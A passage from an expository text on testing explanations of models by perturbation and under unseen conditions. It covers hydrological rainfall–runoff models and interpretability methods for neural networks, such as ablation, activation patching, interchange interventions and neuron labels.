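Xia did not use the Australian catchments while developing the model, so the result there is the strongest. Groups of three LSTMs still scored 0.003 to 0.012 higher than a group of Xia's models in Britain and the United States. This gap is small enough that hydrologists may no longer have to give up much accuracy to get a model whose parts have a stated purpose. But the scores measure only flow, so measurements of snow, soil and groundwater are still needed to check whether the model's stores hold the right amounts of water.

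## Testing explanations by perturbation

Extra rain at the top of the two-store catchment cannot distinguish model A from model B, but injecting water into the lower store can, because the models predict different flows afterwards. Researchers can test an explanation of a network in the same way. An explanation of what a part does implies how the output should change when someone alters that part, and ideally by how much. Researchers alter the part and compare the output with the prediction, whether or not anyone finds the explanation convincing. Four such tests are common, and each requires a more exact prediction than the one before.

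### Deleting inputs and switching off parts

The simplest test suits feature attributions:

1. Rank the parts of an input by their scores.
2. Delete the highest-ranked parts, for example by painting over them.
3. Run the network again and record how far the output falls.
4. Delete randomly chosen parts of the same size, for comparison.

The made-up pneumonia classifier gave seven points to an image with a hospital label and a little haze. Painting over the label lowers the score to one, while painting over the haze lowers it only to six. This supports the explanation that the label added six of the points, even though that explanation looks absurd. A radiologist would prefer the explanation that the haze added six, but then painting over the haze would have lowered the score to one.

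Real networks are harder to test like this, because an X-ray with a grey square is unlike any image in the training data. A network might respond to the square as it does to dense tissue and raise its score, so the change in output would reflect both the removal of the haze and the reaction to the square. The same doubt applies to the LSTMs that received one artificially warm day. A patch of healthy lung from another image makes a better replacement, though the join may also be unusual. Deleting one clue can also have no effect on the output when several clues are each enough for the answer.

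Ablation applies the same idea inside the network. The researcher switches off a unit, an attention head or a whole circuit and sees what the network can no longer do. The researcher has to replace the missing activity with something, and the choice matters. Setting a unit to zero can put it in a state it never normally reaches, for example if its activity usually varies between 5 and 7. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats every replacement, whether zero or the unit's average, as a change whose size differs from one input to the next. Another option is to use activity from a similar input that lacks the relevant detail. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73. Activity from the same sentence with 1901 in place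 of 1973 keeps the grammar and the subject but removes the need for a number above 73.

### Copying activity from one run into another

Activation patching replaces a part's activity with activity from a different run, and looks for a specific new answer. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe it with famous landmarks:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store the activity of one part.
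2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", which it normally completes with "Rome".
3. During this second run, replace the part's activity with the stored activity.
4. See whether the model now answers "Paris".

This is a harder test to pass than ablation, because many kinds of damage would stop a model from answering "Rome" but few would make it answer "Paris".

Patching can still give misleading results for a part whose effect depends on other parts. Suppose the output is the product of P and Q, which are both 1 in the first run and both 0 in the second. Copying P alone from the first run into the second gives 1 × 0 = 0, so P seems to have no effect, but switching P off in the first run takes the output from 1 to 0. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that patching scores generally include such interactions. In the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to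 complete a sentence with the right name, they hide some parts and make others look more important than they are.

The most exacting of the four tests is the interchange intervention, which Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, built into a general method. The researcher first writes the explanation as a small algorithm with named intermediate values, and proposes a location in the network for each value. Then the researcher copies the activity at one location from a donor run into another run, makes the matching swap in the algorithm, and compares the two outputs. The score is

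interchange accuracy = swaps in which the network's output equals the algorithm's / all swaps

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that adds three numbers, a, b and c. A person might add the first two and then the third, so a natural explanation is that some location in the network holds a + b. A rival explanation is that the location holds b + c. The researcher runs the network on (1, 2, 3) but replaces the location's activity with its activity from a donor run on (4, 5, 6). If the location holds a + b, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If it holds b + c, the output should be 1 + 5 + 6, which is also 12. An output of 12 therefore can't distinguish between the two explanations. Here are the predictions for three donor runs, with one more rival added.

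| Donor run | If the location holds a + b | If it holds b + c | If it holds a + c |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 5, 6) | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| (4, 5, 7) | 12 | 13 | 13 |
| (4, 6, 8) | 13 | 15 | 14 |

An output of 12 with the second donor would rule out both rival accounts. An output of 13 would rule out only a + b, and separating the other two accounts would take something like the third donor. The accounts a + b and b + c predict the same output whenever the first and last numbers change by the same amount. If all the numbers are drawn at random from 1 to 10, this happens in 6.7% of swaps, so a wrong account would still score 6.7%. Geiger and colleagues require agreement for every possible pair of inputs, which avoids the problem here, but nobody can try every pair of inputs to a language model.

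Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ran this experiment on GPT-2 small after training it to add three numbers from 1 to 10 perfectly. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns which directions in the activity (weighted mixtures of units) to swap so that the outputs match the algorithm's. In the first four layers, the accounts on which the three numbers were still separate did well. In later layers, a + b scored higher than b + c or a + c, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and can use the first number, but not the third, when it processes the second. The account a person would think of first was therefore the best of the three, but only partly accurate. Pîslar and colleagues got better results by letting different accounts apply to different inputs.

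The explanation that the location holds the total, a + b + c, scored perfectly at every layer, even the first ones, where the network had not yet added anything. A swap that copies all three numbers from the donor run produces the donor's total, whatever form the numbers are in. A perfect score is therefore weak evidence for an explanation that predicts only that the network will give the donor's answer.

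Plausible explanations can fail interchange tests. People learn to carry when they add, so they might expect a model that adds long numbers to store the carry somewhere. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) trained swaps meant to exchange the carry between two four-digit problems, which should have changed exactly one digit of the answer. On new problems, the swaps worked 1.6% of the time in one version of the model and 12.5% in another. They also rarely worked during tuning (3.1% and 9.4%), so the carry may be stored in a form that the search could not find. Geiger and colleagues had a more informative failure when they tested whether two networks followed the logical rules behind a difficult set of inference questions. A BERT model that answered 88% of the questions correctly partly followed the rules, while an LSTM that answered 46%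 correctly showed no such structure.

### Backup parts

When one part of a network is removed, other parts may change what they do. In GPT-2 small, three attention heads called name movers copy the right name to the end of the sentence. When researchers switched them off, other heads that are normally almost inactive did some of the copying. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports a similar response in a larger model recalling facts, where removing one attention layer increased the effect of another. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this compensation for every head of a Pythia model with a billion weights, across a million words and word fragments. For many heads in later layers, other parts of the model compensated only partly, so removing the head still caused a small, noticeable change.

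This can severely distort a ranking of parts. Suppose a lead head adds 4 to the score of the right name, and a backup head adds 3, but only when the lead is removed. Removing the lead lowers the score by 1, removing the backup has no effect, and removing both lowers it by 4. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tried to pick out eight known backup heads in GPT-2 small. Removing heads one at a time hardly distinguished the backups from the rest (AUC 0.60), but doing so with the three name movers already off raised the AUC to 0.94.

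Some of this apparent repair may come from counterweights, heads that subtract part of what the lead head adds and stop when it is removed. If the lead head adds 4 points and a second head always subtracts a quarter of that, the total is 3, so removing the lead head lowers the total by 3 points instead of 4. The second head has only stopped subtracting, though it looks as if another part made up the missing point. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* finds that this kind of opposition is already present in the intact model, and that in GPT-2 small's name task all seven heads that fitted its predicted pattern were counterweights. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports both effects in a Pythia model when ten heads were removed one by one. The backups' contribution grew, and heads that had been suppressing the answer almost stopped doing so.

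A small effect after ablation is therefore weak evidence against an explanation. *The Hydra Effect* raises the question of whether responsibility for an output lies with the component that produces it in the intact network or with those that compensate after its removal. An explanation of what the network normally does has to identify the original component. The backups matter more to someone who wants to remove a behaviour.

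### A patch through an unused pathway

Makelov and colleagues showed that patching can succeed at a location that plays no part in the answer. Their example is a network that outputs its input. It has three internal units, h₁, h₂ and h₃. For an input x, h₁ and h₃ are both x, h₂ is always 0, and the output is 2h₂ + h₃. h₁ has no effect on the output, and h₂ would affect it but never varies, so only h₃ carries the input to the output. The table shows a run on 1 with activity copied from a run on 5.

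| | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run on 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary run on 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Run on 1, with h₃ from the run on 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Run on 1, with the sum h₁ + h₂ from the run on 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The last patch sets the sum of h₁ and h₂ to 5 and leaves their difference at 1, which makes them 3 and 2. The output changes to 5, as it would if the network stored its input in that sum. But the patch works by giving h₂ a value it never has in an ordinary run.

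They then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small. If a location records which name came first, copying its activity from "John and Mary went to the store" into "Mary and John went to the store" should make the model choose the wrong name. They used DAS to find two directions. One was in a block of layer 8 units that earlier work had found unimportant for this task. The other was in the residual stream, the running total to which every part of the model adds its output. They also repeated each patch without the "disconnected" portion of the direction, which does not affect the relevant later parts. A fall of 100% in the table means the model no longer favors the right name on average, and a larger fall means it favors the wrong one.

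| What they copied | Fall in preference for the right name | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole block | −8% | 0.0% |
| The direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the disconnected portion | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the disconnected portion | 127.5% | 63.1% |

For the direction in the block, most of the effect depended on a part that cannot influence the output by itself. Makelov and colleagues even found a more effective direction after replacing the block's weights with random numbers. The direction in the residual stream passed the same checks, so they do not reject the method as a whole.

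Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. They say these are facts about how networks represent information, and that the test for the illusion would also reject h₃. When they remove the disconnected portion of h₃ and patch along what remains, the output is 1.8 instead of 5. But they get 1.8 because they leave the shortened direction at its reduced length. Restoring it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues' definition of a patch requires, gives an output of 5, so h₃ passes. The sum h₁ + h₂ passes too, because this tiny network's output depends on only one direction, and copying that direction always gives the donor's answer. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test works. In GPT-2, where later layers read hundreds of directions, the test did separate the two locations.

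Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. They regard a patch that changes 4% of answers as a failure to find anything, when the model gets about 92% right and successful studies of this kind report around 85%. In their original paper, Makelov and colleagues defend the result by arguing that several parts of the model contribute to the answer, so three parts that each shifted the preference by half would together change it. Wu and colleagues also criticise an experiment on facts such as the Eiffel Tower's location, in which each direction was trained on a single pair of facts. Like the account in which a location holds the total, such a direction only has to reproduce the donor's answer, and it would probably fail on other facts.

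I think the first row of the table is the strongest evidence on the main question, and it doesn't depend on a theory of directions. If the block normally gave the model information about which name came first, copying the whole block should have moved the answer at least a little towards the wrong name. Instead, the answer moved slightly away from that name.

### How often patches work for the wrong reason

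Researchers cannot easily tell how common this is, because nobody knows which successful patches in an ordinary network worked for the wrong reason. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, avoided this problem by planting extra pathways in four language models with up to seven billion weights. The pathways were inactive on every test sentence, so the models behaved as before. Liu and Chen could tell which of 1,405,500 interventions had depended on the pathways by switching them off.

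One task was to continue sentences like "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". For three of the four kinds of pathway, 81–100% of the successful swaps that DAS learned worked mainly through the planted pathway. When Liu and Chen barred DAS from the directions that carried the genuine information, it still succeeded 8–26% of the time, mostly through the planted pathways. Training that rewards only the right output will lead a method to use whichever pathway is easiest.

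*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that three popular methods, including DAS, often push activity outside its normal range. On the pronoun task, however, rejecting patches for producing unnatural activity would have tended to remove the genuine ones, because patches that worked through planted pathways were typically closer to normal activity. A more effective test was to force later units back into their normal range and check whether the patch still produced the same answer.

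Using this check, Liu and Chen found that in models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful standard patches and swaps relied on unusual activity in later units. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B on a grammar task, where 49 of 154 successes did so when DAS could not use the main directions. The check caught 80–94% of wrong-mechanism successes when a planted pathway pushed single units out of their range, but at most 2.6% when every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural. Wrong-mechanism successes that the check can detect therefore seem rare in ordinary use, but it is unknown how common the others are.

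### Alignments that fit any network

DAS normally looks for straight directions in a network's activity, but an interchange test does not require this. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, any network that solves a task can be matched perfectly with any algorithm for it if the map between them can be as complicated as the researcher likes. The main assumption is that different inputs always produce different activity. A flexible enough map can then, in effect, run the algorithm itself by recognising both inputs in a swap, working out the algorithm's answer, and writing in whatever activity makes the network give that answer.

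This is also possible in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million weights against an algorithm for the name task that first determines the order of the names. With a flexible map, untrained models reached an interchange accuracy of 100%. In the largest model, the most flexible map had nearly perfect accuracy throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. An interchange score can fail the random-network control as badly as a saliency map.

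Two of their other results are more encouraging. When they allowed only straight directions, the score rose roughly in step with the model's ability. When they tested a flexible map on names it had not been trained on, its accuracy was low, which suggests that it had memorised the training names. Researchers can therefore protect themselves by testing on new material and by running the same search on a random network. Restricting the search to straight directions also helps, but it assumes that networks store information along such directions, and there is good evidence that they store some of it in other ways.

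### What well-known circuits passed

Shi and colleagues turned the usual claims about circuits into statistical tests. Three of the tests are strict:

- Equivalence: on a random input, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to do better, with a chance between 40% and 60%.
- Independence: with the circuit switched off, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to the performance of the full model.
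- Minimality: every connection should matter more than a connection from a random path that the researcher adds to the circuit.

The tests covered six circuits. Two came from networks that researchers had built to run a specific program, so the correct circuit was known. The other four came from trained models and involved copying repeated text, completing names, choosing a later year, and filling in the names of variables in a program's documentation.

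| Test | Two known circuits | Repeated text | Names | Later year | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | passed | failed | failed | failed | failed |
| Independence | passed | passed | failed | failed | failed |
| Minimality | passed | passed | failed | failed | passed |

The failures are stronger evidence than the passes, because a circuit passes the first two tests if it shows no significant departure from the ideal, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often these tests miss a real departure. The two circuits that failed every test are also the only ones from GPT-2 small; the others come from much smaller models.

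Those two circuits still reproduced the model's behaviour better than random circuits that contained 90% of its connections, but they were not minimal. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the connections from the circuit for years, and a fifth from the one for names, with little effect.

In the tests with names and years, removing the circuit did more damage than removing the entire model. This happened when the researchers replaced the missing activity with activity from a similar sentence, but not when they used zeros. They would have missed this difference if they had tried only one kind of replacement. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge the circuit.

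### What a passed test supports

An explanation that passes one of these tests has survived those interventions on those inputs, and so has any rival that predicts the same outcomes. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) describes a patching score more formally as an average over a population of tests that somebody chose. Suppose a location holds a + b, but a and c change by the same amount in 90% of the swaps. The explanation b + c would then score 90%, and a reader who saw only that score would think it nearly right. Reporting which rivals the swaps could have ruled out is more informative. It also helps to sort the inputs, as *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) does, into groups within which swaps succeed and a remainder that the explanation does not cover.

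Plausibility still has a role here, because people have to think of explanations before they can test them. Pîslar and colleagues could test every pair that GPT-2 might add first because there were only three numbers. Nobody can list all the possibilities for a more complicated task, so an explanation that nobody finds plausible may never be tested, and the one that passes may be only the best of those people thought of.

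A wrong explanation is less likely to pass several kinds of test than one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends a pattern of evidence for circuits: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effects carry over to new examples. Even when the explanation is right, backup parts can preserve the behaviour after ablation, so that result warrants a closer look before researchers reject the circuit.

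The value of a passed test also depends on the claim. If an engineer only wants to change a model's answer, a patch through an unused pathway may be enough. Makelov and colleagues show that a well-known method for rewriting facts in language models is roughly equivalent to an intervention along one direction. This would explain why the method works even in layers where the fact does not seem to be stored. An engineer could use it to make a model say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome without learning where the model stored the original fact.

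## Predicting behaviour under unseen conditions

An explanation that holds for one range of inputs may fail for another, so a good test is whether it predicts what happens under conditions not used to build it. Researchers more often use a held-out sample, data from the same source that they set aside in advance. This exposes a model or explanation that has merely memorised its examples, but it is a weak test of anything else, because accidental correlations in the first sample usually recur in the second. Zech and colleagues' pneumonia network did well on new images from the two hospitals that supplied its training data, but markedly worse on images from Indiana. Likewise, more years of ordinary rain would never distinguish between models A and B.

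Even a long record covers few of the conditions that could occur. *HydroTuring* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a catchment whose state depends on six quantities, such as rainfall, temperature and soil moisture. If each can take ten levels, there are a million combinations, and forty years of daily measurements (14,610 days) cover at most 1.5% of them. A model's score on a held-out decade is little evidence of how it would perform under the remaining combinations, because that decade mostly repeats the conditions of the other decades.

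### Klemeš's four tests

Klemeš (1986), in *Operational testing of hydrological simulation models*, proposed that the difficulty of a test should match the difficulty of the task the model will face. Refsgaard (2007), in *Hydrological Modelling and River Basin Management*, describes the four tests in the scheme:

- The split-sample test suits a river with a long record and stable conditions. The modeller calibrates on one part of the record and tests on the other. For six catchments in the Narmada basin in India, Refsgaard and his colleagues typically calibrated on three years and tested on another three.
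- The differential split-sample test is for predictions about changed conditions. To predict flow in a wetter climate, the modeller calibrates on dry years and tests on wet ones. The change need not be in the weather: where a waterworks has started pumping groundwater, the modeller can calibrate on the years before and test on the years after.
- The proxy-basin test is for a river without a gauge. The modeller takes two gauged catchments in the same region, calibrates on each and tests on the other. Both results must be acceptable, and they must be similar.
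- The proxy-basin differential split-sample test combines the last two. The modeller might calibrate on dry years in one catchment and test on wet years in another.

Klemeš called the power of these tests "rather modest" and wrote that passing them is necessary but not sufficient for a model to be adequate. They check only the simulated output against observations, so if the wettest years on record never filled B's upper store, A and B would both pass a differential test. Kirchner also supports differential tests, but Andréassian, Perrin and colleagues (2009) found in *Crash tests for a standardized evaluation of hydrological models* that hydrologists still rarely used any of the four tests except the split-sample test more than 20 years after Klemeš proposed them.

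### Results from France, Australia and Zimbabwe

Andréassian and colleagues suggest that disappointing results may be one reason. They report results from all four tests of GR4J, a model with four free parameters, on 600 French catchments. The scores are Nash-Sutcliffe efficiencies calculated on the square root of flow, which gives floods less weight.

| Test | What changed after calibration | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
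|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split-sample | The period | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Differential split-sample | The period and its climate | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Proxy-basin | The catchment | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Both combined | The catchment and the climate | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.74 |

Moving the model to another catchment lowered the median by about 0.25 from the split-sample test. Changing the climate lowered it by only 0.01, whether or not the catchment changed as well. Andréassian and colleagues call the drop from the split-sample test to the other tests "drastic", but that is true only of the two tests that changed the catchment.

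GR4J's success in the differential test does not show that it can cope with any change of climate. The test can only use contrasts that are present in the record, and the contrast between wetter and drier years in France may have been too small to make the model fail. A low proxy-basin score is also ambiguous, because the equations might suit both catchments even if the parameter values from one do not suit the other.

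Coron, Andréassian and colleagues (2012), in *Crash testing hydrological models in contrasted climate conditions*, chose south-east Australia because its climate varies much more. They calibrated GR4J and two other models on ten-year periods in 216 catchments, and tested each calibration on every other ten-year period that did not overlap with it. Most catchments had 156 such tests. Because some decades are harder to simulate than others, they measured the loss from using borrowed parameters:

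loss = error with parameters from another decade / error with parameters from the same decade − 1

If a model calibrated on a dry decade has an error of 0.50 on that decade, and parameters calibrated on a wet decade give an error of 0.65 on the same dry decade, the loss is 0.65/0.50 − 1, or 30%.

When the calibration and test decades had similar rainfall, the typical loss was already 18–20%. When the calibration decade was 15% wetter, the loss rose to about 30% for GR4J and SIMHYD and 40% for the third model, MORDOR6. The loss was larger when models moved from wet to dry conditions than from dry to wet. Models calibrated in wet decades also tended to predict too much water in dry ones, a dangerous error when planning a city's supply during a drought. Changes in average temperature had no comparable effect, perhaps because water is scarcer than heat in these catchments.

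Results differed greatly between rivers, which the averages don't show. For the Rose River, GR4J did about equally well whichever decade it was calibrated on. For Pranjip Creek, the simulated flows ranged widely, and their order closely followed how wet the calibration decade had been. Coron and colleagues found no catchment characteristic that explained the difference. A modeller therefore can't assume that a model will transfer well on one river because it did so on another with a similar climate.

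Failing these tests shows that a calibrated model is unreliable, but not necessarily that its equations are wrong. Fowler (2016), in *Simulating runoff under a changing climate*, revisited the evidence that such models fail when the climate changes. Calibration keeps only the parameter set that scores best in the calibration period, though a set that scores slightly lower there may do much better in a drought. Fowler found that the usual test often missed sets that worked acceptably in both periods. This is equifinality again, since many sets fitted the wet years well and those years could not determine which one to keep.

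Klemeš's tests can also correct expectations about which model should be better. Refsgaard recalls that the debate over detailed physical models had relied largely on expectations and qualitative arguments because suitable tests were lacking. Many hydrologists assumed that models with more physics in them would be more accurate. *Operational validation and intercomparison of different types of hydrological models* (1996) applied Klemeš's scheme to three catchments in Zimbabwe, where rainfall varies greatly from year to year. It compared three models: a simple one with a few water stores, a detailed physical one, and one in between. All three did equally well when calibrated on at least a year of data. Without any calibration, the more detailed models did marginally better. The physical model looked more like a real catchment, but in most of these tests that did not improve its predictions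 of flow.

### Floods beyond the training range

LSTMs have a limit that ordinary test scores do not reveal. In the usual design, the network's last step calculates flow from its hidden states h₁, h₂ and so on:

flow = b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …

Training fixes b and the weights w, and the design keeps every hidden state between −1 and 1. The predicted flow can therefore never exceed b plus the sum of the absolute values of the weights. With b = 5 and weights of 30 and −20, for example, the limit is 55 mm a day, however much it rains.

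Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, calculated this limit for an LSTM trained on 196 Swiss catchments. It was 73 mm a day, although the training data included flows of up to 183 mm. They then gave the network artificial storms of increasing intensity. In a real catchment, a larger share of the rain usually runs off as the ground fills up, but in the LSTM the share fell. The main reason was that the gates, which control how much new information enters the memory cells, kept out information about the extreme rain, not that the cells had reached their maximum values. *The Extrapolation Dilemma in Hydrology* (2025), a conference abstract by the same team, argues that better training and different settings could address these problems.

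Li and colleagues found a similar weakness in a pre-trained LSTM for flood forecasting. When they added 526 mm of extreme rain, the network predicted that only 35 mm of it would run off. It failed six of the 11 physical tests that applied to it. Conventional models as a group passed 76% of the tests that applied to them, only slightly more than the 74% passed by models that use AI.

Despite these failures, LSTMs sometimes predict large floods as well as the alternatives do. Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events*, left extreme events out of the training data and found that LSTMs still predicted them relatively well compared with two conventional models. Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model*, found that LSTMs and hybrids performed similarly in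 most cases, though the hybrids had slightly smaller errors in the most extreme cases and could produce higher peaks. An LSTM can do well on real floods somewhat larger than those in its training data and still do badly on an artificial storm far beyond them, which is a much harder test.

The artificial storms also test the explanation that an LSTM stores and releases water much as a catchment does, which a hydrologist might give after seeing a memory cell track the snow. If the explanation is right, heavier rain should fill the stores and increase the share that runs off. In the Swiss network's predictions that share fell, so the explanation was wrong for extreme storms, even if it described the network well in ordinary weather.

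### Predictions about a network

Researchers can test explanations of other networks in the same way:

1. State what the explanation claims and which inputs it covers.
2. List regimes within that range that differ from the material behind the explanation.
3. For each regime, write down what the explanation predicts, what a rival explanation predicts and what result would count as a refutation.
4. Run the network and report the result for each regime separately.

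*Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan et al., 2026) gives an example of such a prediction from biology. In 1862, Charles Darwin examined an orchid from Madagascar that kept its nectar at the end of a tube almost 30 cm long. He predicted that the island must have a moth with a tongue long enough to reach it, and other naturalists found the moth over four decades later. Biderman and colleagues complain that AI researchers describe trained models in great detail but rarely predict what they will find. The paper is mainly about predicting the results of training, but the complaint applies just as well to explanations of a finished network.

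Researchers can test language models under unusual conditions more easily than hydrologists can test their models. Coron and colleagues had to rely on droughts that had already occurred in Australia, but anyone with a language model can write a thousand unusual passages and run the model on them the same day.

A counterpart to the proxy-basin test is to try an explanation on another network. Biderman and colleagues note that most research on circuits examines a single model, often at one point in its training. When researchers find a circuit in GPT-2 small, they usually don't know whether a larger version, or a copy trained from a different random start, also has it. In five such copies, He and colleagues found that different pairs of attention heads did the same job. The claim that two particular heads do the job would therefore fail the test in another copy, but the claim that some pair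 is enough would pass in all five.

### Scoring labels by prediction

Labels for single units already have to pass a test of prediction, though usually an easy one. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 write a label for each neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older model. The procedure had three steps:

1. GPT-4 read passages that strongly activated the neuron, along with its activity on each word, and wrote a short label.
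2. Given only the label, GPT-4 estimated the neuron's activity on each word of other passages.
3. The score was based on how well these estimates correlated with the real activity.

Bills and colleagues labelled all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL and scored each label by how well it predicted the neuron's activations on new passages. Just over 1,000 labels, about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8. This test is clearly better than accepting a label because it fits the examples shown with it. But the new passages came from the same collection of text as the old ones, so the test didn't show whether the labels would hold for text from elsewhere. Bolukbasi and colleagues had already found that the pattern a coordinate in BERT seemed to respond to often changed with the source of the sentences.

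The choice of passages can also hide that a label is too broad. Suppose a collection has a million passages, of which 1,000 are legal, and a unit responds to 100 of these and nothing else. A researcher tests the label "legal language" on the five passages that activate the unit most and five random ones. The first five are all legal, and the random ones almost never are, so the label will nearly always get a perfect score, even though the unit does not respond to 900 of the 1,000 legal passages. To discover this, the researcher has to choose passages that fit the label, whether or not they activate the unit.

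Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested labels for neurons in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They read a label as a claim that the neuron responds to all texts about a concept and to no others, so a label is wrong if the neuron misses some of those texts or responds to different ones. They also tested whether changing the neuron's activity altered the model's behaviour as the label implied. They applied both tests to labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. Even the highest-scoring labels had high error rates, and the neurons had little or none of the causal effect that the labels implied.

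"Legal language" is the wrong label for a unit that responds only to contracts, because a reader who relied on the label would expect the unit to respond to court judgments too. This is true even if the unit is useful to someone looking for contracts, and even if "all and only" is too strict because several units may share a concept.

More recent studies, such as those by Heap and colleagues in 2025 and Korznikov and colleagues in 2026, usually test only whether a label can be used to predict which passages or words activate the unit. This takes less work than estimating an activity level for every word. But if the passages come from the original collection, it is still a split-sample test, and a label can score well because of an accidental feature of that collection.

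### A differential test for "fires on legal language"

Suppose a researcher finds a unit in a language model, and the texts that activate it most strongly are contracts, court judgments and terms of service from English websites. The researcher labels it "fires on legal language", meaning text that sets out or interprets people's legal rights and duties. But most of these texts also contain the word "shall" and numbered clauses. A rival explanation is that the unit responds to this style of drafting, whatever the subject.

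New contracts from the same websites cannot distinguish between these explanations, because nearly all such contracts have both features. The researcher chooses kinds of text that have one feature without the other, and collects 100 passages of each without looking at the unit's activity. A passage counts as active if the unit's activity on it exceeds a tenth of its highest value in the original examples. The researcher chooses the cut-offs in the last column before running the model.

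| Regime | "Legal language" predicts | "Drafting style" predicts | Result that would refute "legal language" |
|---|---|---|---|
| New contracts from the same websites | Active | Active | Fewer than 50 active |
| Contracts in plain English, without "shall" or numbered clauses | Active | Inactive | Fewer than 50 active |
| Engineering standards with "shall" and numbered clauses | Inactive | Active | More than 20 active |
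| Contracts in French | Active | Inactive | Fewer than 50 active |

Suppose the unit is active on 92 of the 100 new contracts and on only four of 100 ordinary web pages. The label is then right about 188 of these 200 passages, or 94%, and a researcher who stopped there would be confident in it. But suppose the unit is active on only 15 of the 100 plain-English contracts and on 88 of the 100 engineering standards. The label is right about only 27 of these 200 passages, and both results refute it.

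An average over all the passages could easily hide this. If the plain-English contracts and the standards made up 5% of a large test, and the rest resembled the first 200 passages, the label's overall accuracy would be 0.95 × 94% + 0.05 × 13.5%, or about 90%. Li and colleagues avoid this problem in their river tests by scoring each regime separately.

If the unit had instead been active on 85 of the plain-English contracts and six of the standards, that would have been strong evidence against the drafting-style explanation. It would not have proven the label, because the unit might respond to any text about what people must or may do, including the rules of a board game. Testing that possibility would require another kind of text. Even if a researcher could think of no more rival explanations, passing these tests would be necessary but not sufficient to establish the label, as Klemeš said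 of river models. Showing that the model uses the unit for anything would also require an intervention.

### Circuits and probes on changed material

An explanation of a circuit often contains more than one claim, and changing the prompt can refute one without refuting the others. In the usual account of how GPT-2 small completes "Anna and Tom had lunch, and Tom gave the bill to", the circuit finds the name that appears twice, suppresses it and copies the other. If the prompt also mentions Anna a second time, both names appear twice and this procedure does not favour either.

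Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tried such prompts in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*. The circuit still worked where the procedure should have failed, using all of its original parts and some additional connections. The claim about which parts the circuit uses therefore held up well under the new conditions, but the humanly understandable description of what they do was incomplete. More prompts of the original kind would not have exposed this problem.

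Biderman and colleagues cite a study by Tigges and others that followed circuits through training and across models of different sizes. The high-level mechanisms stayed consistent, even though the components that carried them out could change. This supports explanations that describe a general mechanism more than those that name particular components.

Probes provide a related test of sparse autoencoders. If an autoencoder's units stand for real concepts, a probe that uses a few of them should rely less on accidental features of its training data, and so should work better when the data change. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes built on autoencoder units with ordinary probes on 113 classification tasks, under four difficult conditions: few examples, classes of unequal size, wrong training labels, and test data that differed from the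 training data. The autoencoder probes had no consistent advantage over a well-chosen ordinary probe.

In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect harmful requests, then tested them on kinds of request that were not in the training data, including attempts to trick the model into answering. Ordinary probes still did very well, but probes that used about 20 autoencoder units did distinctly worse on the new requests, even though they had fitted the training data.

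These results are evidence against the idea that the units people can label also stay reliable when conditions change. They are weaker evidence against any particular label, because an autoencoder reproduces a model's activity imperfectly. Even if every label is right, a probe may fail because the autoencoder has lost information the probe needs.

### Failure and the scope of a claim

A defender of an explanation can always reply that a failure under new conditions only shows where the explanation stops applying. Newton's laws fail near the speed of light, yet engineers rightly use them to build bridges. Jacovi and Goldberg warned against rejecting an explanation of a network over a single counterexample. On this view, the engineering standards and the plain-English contracts show only that the explanation "fires on legal language" is limited to traditional contracts on English websites.

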